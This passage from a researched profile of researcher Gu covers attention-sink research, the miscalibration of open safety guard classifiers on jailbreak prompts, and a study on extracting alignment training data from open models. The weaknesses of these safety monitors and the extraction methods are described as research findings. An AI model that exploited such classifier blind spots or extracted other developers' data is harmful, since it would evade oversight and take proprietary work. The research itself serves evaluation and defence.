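They tested nine openly available models on 12 benchmarks. The lowest average errors were 14.4% on prompts, for WildGuard, and 11.4% on responses, for MD-Judge. The researchers regard errors above 10% as poor. Several models gave most of their answers with over 90% confidence, whether or not that confidence was justified.

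Calibration was worse on jailbreak prompts. WildGuard classified most of them correctly, with an F1 score of 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%, so a developer could not rely on its confidence to pick out doubtful cases for human review. Calibration also depended on which chatbot had written the response being classified. Llama-Guard's calibration error was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar.

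Liu and colleagues found part of the cause by testing the guard models on nearly empty inputs. When the entire prompt was a blank space, Llama-Guard gave it a 75.5% chance of being safe. When the prompt was the single word "unsafe", that fell to 18.2%, although the word alone is harmless. They also gave a later version, Llama-Guard 3, blank responses to judge. It rated these 62.9% likely to be safe after harmless prompts but only 16.4% after harmful ones, so it was partly judging the prompt instead of the response.

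The researchers tried corrections that don't require retraining. Temperature scaling divides the model's scores by a constant to make its confidence less extreme. It helped most models a little on responses. Contextual calibration measures the model's bias on a blank input and adjusts for it. This lowered Llama-Guard's average error on prompts from 28.5% to 25.8%, but raised MD-Judge's error on responses from 11.4% to 33.3%. No correction worked for every model, and Liu and colleagues want developers to test calibration whenever they release a new guard model.

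## Attention sinks, Google DeepMind and his present role, 2024 to 2026

Gu's third main paper from Sea AI Lab is about the tendency of language models to direct much of their attention to the first token of a text, even when it is a word like "the" or a marker with no meaning. The paper came out in 2024, and ICLR 2025 accepted it as a Spotlight.

According to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, a researcher there coined the name "attention sink" in 2023 while trying to make models handle very long conversations. When he saved memory by dropping the oldest tokens, the models produced nonsense. His method, StreamingLLM, permanently keeps the first four tokens along with the most recent ones, and models using it stayed stable over four million tokens.

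### What is an attention sink?

Suppose an attention head is processing the fourth token of a text, and none of the four tokens it can draw on is relevant. If all four have a score of 0, softmax gives each a weight of 0.25, so the head's output is an average of four irrelevant values. Softmax cannot give them all a weight of zero because the weights must add up to one.

Suppose the first token has a score of 5 and the others still have 0. The first token's weight is $e^5/(e^5+3)$, or about 0.98, and the others get less than 0.01 each. If the first token's value is also close to zero, so is the head's output. The block adds that output to the existing representation of the token being processed, which barely changes. The first token is then a sink, and researchers call the result an approximate "no-op", short for "no operation".

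### When sinks appear, and where

Gu and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of its attention on average over a 64-token text. (If attention were spread evenly, the first token would get about 7%.) These are the percentages of heads with a sink:

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
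| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

Attention sinks appear even in random text, so they don't depend on meaning. In three of the models, they disappear when the input is one token repeated, because those models compute the same internal state for every copy, including the first, and attention spreads across them. GPT-2 keeps its sink because it adds a position code to each token, which makes the copies differ.

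Sinks appeared even in a model with 14 million parameters, and training models to chat made little difference. The researchers therefore looked for the cause in pre-training. They trained LLaMA-style models with about 60 million parameters on 5 billion tokens. Sinks emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000, and by the end of training 18.2% of attention heads had one.

Lower learning rates delayed and weakened the sinks. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, strengthened them up to a point. The share of heads with a sink rose from 15.2% with no penalty to 41.1% with a penalty five times the usual one, though the model then predicted text slightly less well. Sinks disappeared when the researchers trained for the same number of steps on much less data.

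They could also move the sink. When they replaced the first two tokens of every training text with random ones, the sink moved to the second token. When they always put the same token in second or third place, the sink moved there. But when they let each token attend only to a window of recent tokens, the sink stayed on the first token of the whole text. Later tokens whose windows did not include it usually had no sink, and when the windows were small, no sink formed.

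The first token works well as a sink because it can attend only to itself, so the rest of the text never affects its internal state. In LLaMA3-8B, that state contained a few enormous numbers, known as "massive activations". The token's value was small, and its key pointed in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, which gave it high attention scores. Gu and colleagues concluded that the first token acts as a "key bias", a fixed key that absorbs spare attention.

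To test this, they gave each head an artificial key with a value of zero. Sinks formed on the artificial key in 73.3% of heads and disappeared from the first token, while the model predicted text as well as before. Adding only an artificial value had almost no effect. When they gave the artificial key a large value, the sinks moved back to the first token. This is good evidence that sinks form only where they contribute almost nothing to the output.

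### What happens without softmax?

Gu and colleagues then replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which converts each score separately to a number between 0 and 1, so all the weights can be near zero. Only 0.4% of heads had a sink, and the model's loss on new text was 3.70, compared with 3.73 for softmax. When they kept the sigmoid but rescaled the weights to add up to one, 30.2% of heads had a sink. The rescaling, rather than the shape of the softmax function, therefore seems to cause the sinks.

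At 1 billion parameters, the sigmoid reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45.1% to 2.5% but raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. The researchers tested no larger models and left open whether sinks make models better at practical tasks.

### Do sinks keep tokens from blurring together?

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues asked what attention sinks are useful for. Gu was the third of seven authors, and the team reused his measure of sinks, his training setup and his code.

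They argue that sinks prevent "over-mixing". Each attention layer blends information across tokens, which can make them hard to tell apart after many layers. In a simplified example, two tokens have values 0 and 1. If each layer replaces a token's value with 75% of its own and 25% of the other's, the gap between them halves at each layer and is about 0.001 after ten layers. If a sink takes up most of the attention, so that only 1% comes from the other token, the gap after ten layers is still about 0.82.

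Barbero and colleagues derived an upper limit on how much a change in token $i$ can affect token $j$ after $L$ layers:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(L)} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(1)}$$

Here $C$ limits how much any one layer can amplify a change, and each $\bar\alpha$ is the attention at one step of a path from $i$ to $j$, summed over the heads. Longer texts and deeper models have more paths, so the researchers expected them to have stronger sinks. (An upper limit can suggest this but not prove it.)

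Experiments supported the prediction about length. In models of about 120 million parameters, sinks were nearly absent after training on texts of 128 tokens and much more common after training on longer ones. This fits Gu's earlier result with small windows.

The evidence on model size is more mixed. With a stricter threshold of 80% of the attention, 46.0% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B had a sink, compared with 73.5% in the 70B model and 78.3% in the 405B model. But Gu and colleagues had compared sizes within five model families and found a clear trend in only one.

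The researchers also changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, and the change spread further through the model when they removed the marker that starts every text. But removing the marker can break a model, which weakens this evidence. In their own small models that had always seen a start marker in training, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The wider spread in Gemma may therefore be partly due to the model malfunctioning, and not only to the absence of sinks.

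### Where the two accounts agree and differ

Both papers treat the sink as a way for an attention head to do almost nothing. Gu's earlier paper explains why softmax makes this workaround necessary, and the later one explains why it is useful for a head to do so little. They disagree about whether models need sinks, which Barbero and colleagues call "necessary for effective long-context learning", while Gu's sigmoid models did about as well without sinks.

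In his slides *Demystifying Attention Sink in LLMs and its Applications to Architecture Design*, Gu reconciles the two by arguing that models need a no-op and that a sink is only one way to get it. That seems right, although he trained the small sigmoid models on texts of 2,048 tokens, so they are a weak test of long contexts.

Later work supports parts of both accounts. In *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) found that spreading attention more evenly does make tokens more similar in most heads of the models they measured. But a head can also prevent mixing if each token attends only to itself, so over-mixing alone doesn't explain why models form sinks. They calculate that sinks usually require smaller parameters than this alternative, which may be why weight decay encouraged sinks in Gu's experiments.

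*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that any softmax model must have sinks to solve one class of tasks, in which the model must respond to a trigger and otherwise do nothing. The result doesn't extend to other kinds of attention.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 200 studies in *Attention Sink in Transformers*. They trace sinks to the requirement that attention weights sum to one, and treat the sigmoid result as causal evidence for this. They describe massive activations as the mechanism that maintains sinks. It is still unclear how high attention and small value vectors reinforce each other during training, or what makes the value vectors shrink.

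The mechanism behind attention sinks may also vary between models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reports that removing a learned constant from the queries was enough to greatly weaken the sinks in the smallest GPT-2.

### Does this work explain GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next?

On his homepage, Gu writes that his 2024 paper "can explain the motivations" of a feature in both Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and GPT-OSS, the pair of open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025. He makes a similar claim linking his paper with Barbero to Alibaba's Qwen3-Next.

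GPT-OSS has one extra learned number $b$ in each attention head. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of token $j$ for token $i$, the weight becomes

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b) + \sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}$$

If four irrelevant tokens each have a score of 0 and $b = 5$, their weights add up to only about 0.03. The rest of the attention adds nothing to the head's output, so the head doesn't have to use the first token as a sink.

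OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes this as "similar to off-by-one attention and attention sinks". It cites an essay by Evan Miller for off-by-one attention and the StreamingLLM paper for attention sinks, but not Gu's paper. MIT HAN Lab overstates the connection by saying that the card "explicitly attributes" the design to StreamingLLM, since the card notes only a similarity and doesn't identify the source of the idea. The formula is closest to Miller's proposal, which amounts to fixing $b$ at 0. The MIT researchers had trained a model with an extra token as its sink, and they acknowledge that OpenAI's version is different and simpler. Gu's artificial key with zero value is also close, but its score varies with the query, whereas $b$ is the same for every token.

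The general idea is older than these designs. Su and colleagues credit the paper *Quantizable Transformers* with one of the earliest explanations of sinks as no-ops, and Gu's paper cites it.

Gu claims that his work explains the design but does not claim to have inspired it, and his best argument comes from the window experiments. Half the layers in GPT-OSS let each token draw on only about 128 recent tokens. In those layers, most tokens in a long text can't reach the first token, and Gu had found that no substitute sink forms. The extra number still gives those tokens a no-op. Xiaomi's engineers copied OpenAI's design and reported in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) that it greatly improved models with such windows. They cite Gu's paper only as one of four works on a theory they consider unsettled.

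Some evidence also goes against Gu's explanation. Gu says in his slides that the extra number makes a strong first-token sink unnecessary and so reduces massive activations. But *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that the smaller GPT-OSS model still has first-token sinks in some layers and not others, probably because only some layers can attend to that token. The researchers suspect that the model still relies on massive activations there. Gu's small models with artificial keys had no massive activations, so his result may not fully apply to GPT-OSS.

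The claim about Qwen3-Next concerns gated attention, in which the model multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token, and numbers near zero switch the head off. Qiu, Wang and colleagues compared more than 30 variants at Alibaba in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025). Gating reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, improved predictions and made training more stable.

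Qiu and colleagues cite Gu's 2024 paper as one of three explanations of sinks. They credit the better performance to two other properties: a more flexible calculation and gate values that are mostly small. Over-mixing may help explain why switching heads off is useful, but nothing here suggests that it was Alibaba's motivation.

### Student researcher at Google DeepMind

In his last months at Sea AI Lab, Gu also contributed to *SkyLadder* (2025), led by Tongyao Zhu. It showed that language models perform better and train faster when they start with short stretches of text that gradually lengthen than when they are trained on long stretches throughout.

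Gu joined Google DeepMind as a student researcher in May 2025. He worked in London until October and in Singapore from November to January 2026. His hosts were Petar Veličković, a co-author of the first-token paper, and Larisa Markeeva. He also worked closely with Razvan Pascanu, another co-author, and Soham De.

He worked on reasoning and on tools for debugging language models. He lists an open-source toolkit for inspecting Google's Gemma models and a 2025 technical report, *Parallel and Sequential Test-Time-Scaling in Large Reasoning Models*. Test-time scaling means using more computation to answer a question, for example by making several attempts in parallel or reasoning for longer.

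### Can a model give away its training data?

Gu returned to memorisation, the subject of his first main paper at Sea AI Lab, in a project with DeepMind researchers. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) showed that models with public parameters can reproduce much of their "alignment data". The researchers use this term for the examples that developers carefully choose to teach models skills such as mathematics, following instructions and safe behaviour. This data is expensive to collect and can be a company's main advantage over its competitors.

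Many of the reproduced examples differed from the originals only in small details, such as the wrong options in a multiple-choice question, so comparing the texts character by character missed most of them. The researchers found at least ten times as many matches when they compared meanings, using a model that turns each text into a list of numbers. They had to choose the cut-off for a match by hand, so the exact count depends partly on their judgement.

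They then trained OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 930,000 extracted examples and compared it with one trained on the original data. The model trained on extracted examples scored higher on a set of school mathematics problems (78.5% against 73.8%) and about the same on general knowledge. It scored lower on harder mathematics (17.1% against 20.8%) and much lower on following precise instructions (50.3% against 66.2%).

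Gu ran the experiments on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets a reward for correct answers. This training doesn't directly teach a model to repeat the questions, but a model trained this way reproduced some of them word for word. Training had raised the probability it gave to some questions from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. In another experiment, the researchers extracted 57,000 problems from a trained model and used them to train a fresh copy of the base model. The copy did about as well as the trained model on four mathematics tests.

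These results matter for distillation, the common practice of training one model on another's output. If the output contains close copies of the first model's training data, the second model's developer gets some of that data too, perhaps without knowing it. But the researchers used Gemini 2.5 to clean the extracted examples, which may account for some of their quality. The method also doesn't work directly on closed models, which users can reach only through a company's service.

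### Last documented position

Gu's last documented position, listed on his homepage on 7 January 2026, is student researcher at Google DeepMind. He was also a final-year doctoral candidate at NUS. The page gave February 2026 as the end of his doctorate, but it predates that month and so does not confirm that he finished. He was looking for a full-time job as a research scientist or member of technical staff, and hoped to apply language models and agents to scientific discovery.

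A copy of Gu's homepage stored in May 2026 still says he is at DeepMind in London and looking for a job. But its text is older than the January version's, so it doesn't show where he was working in May.
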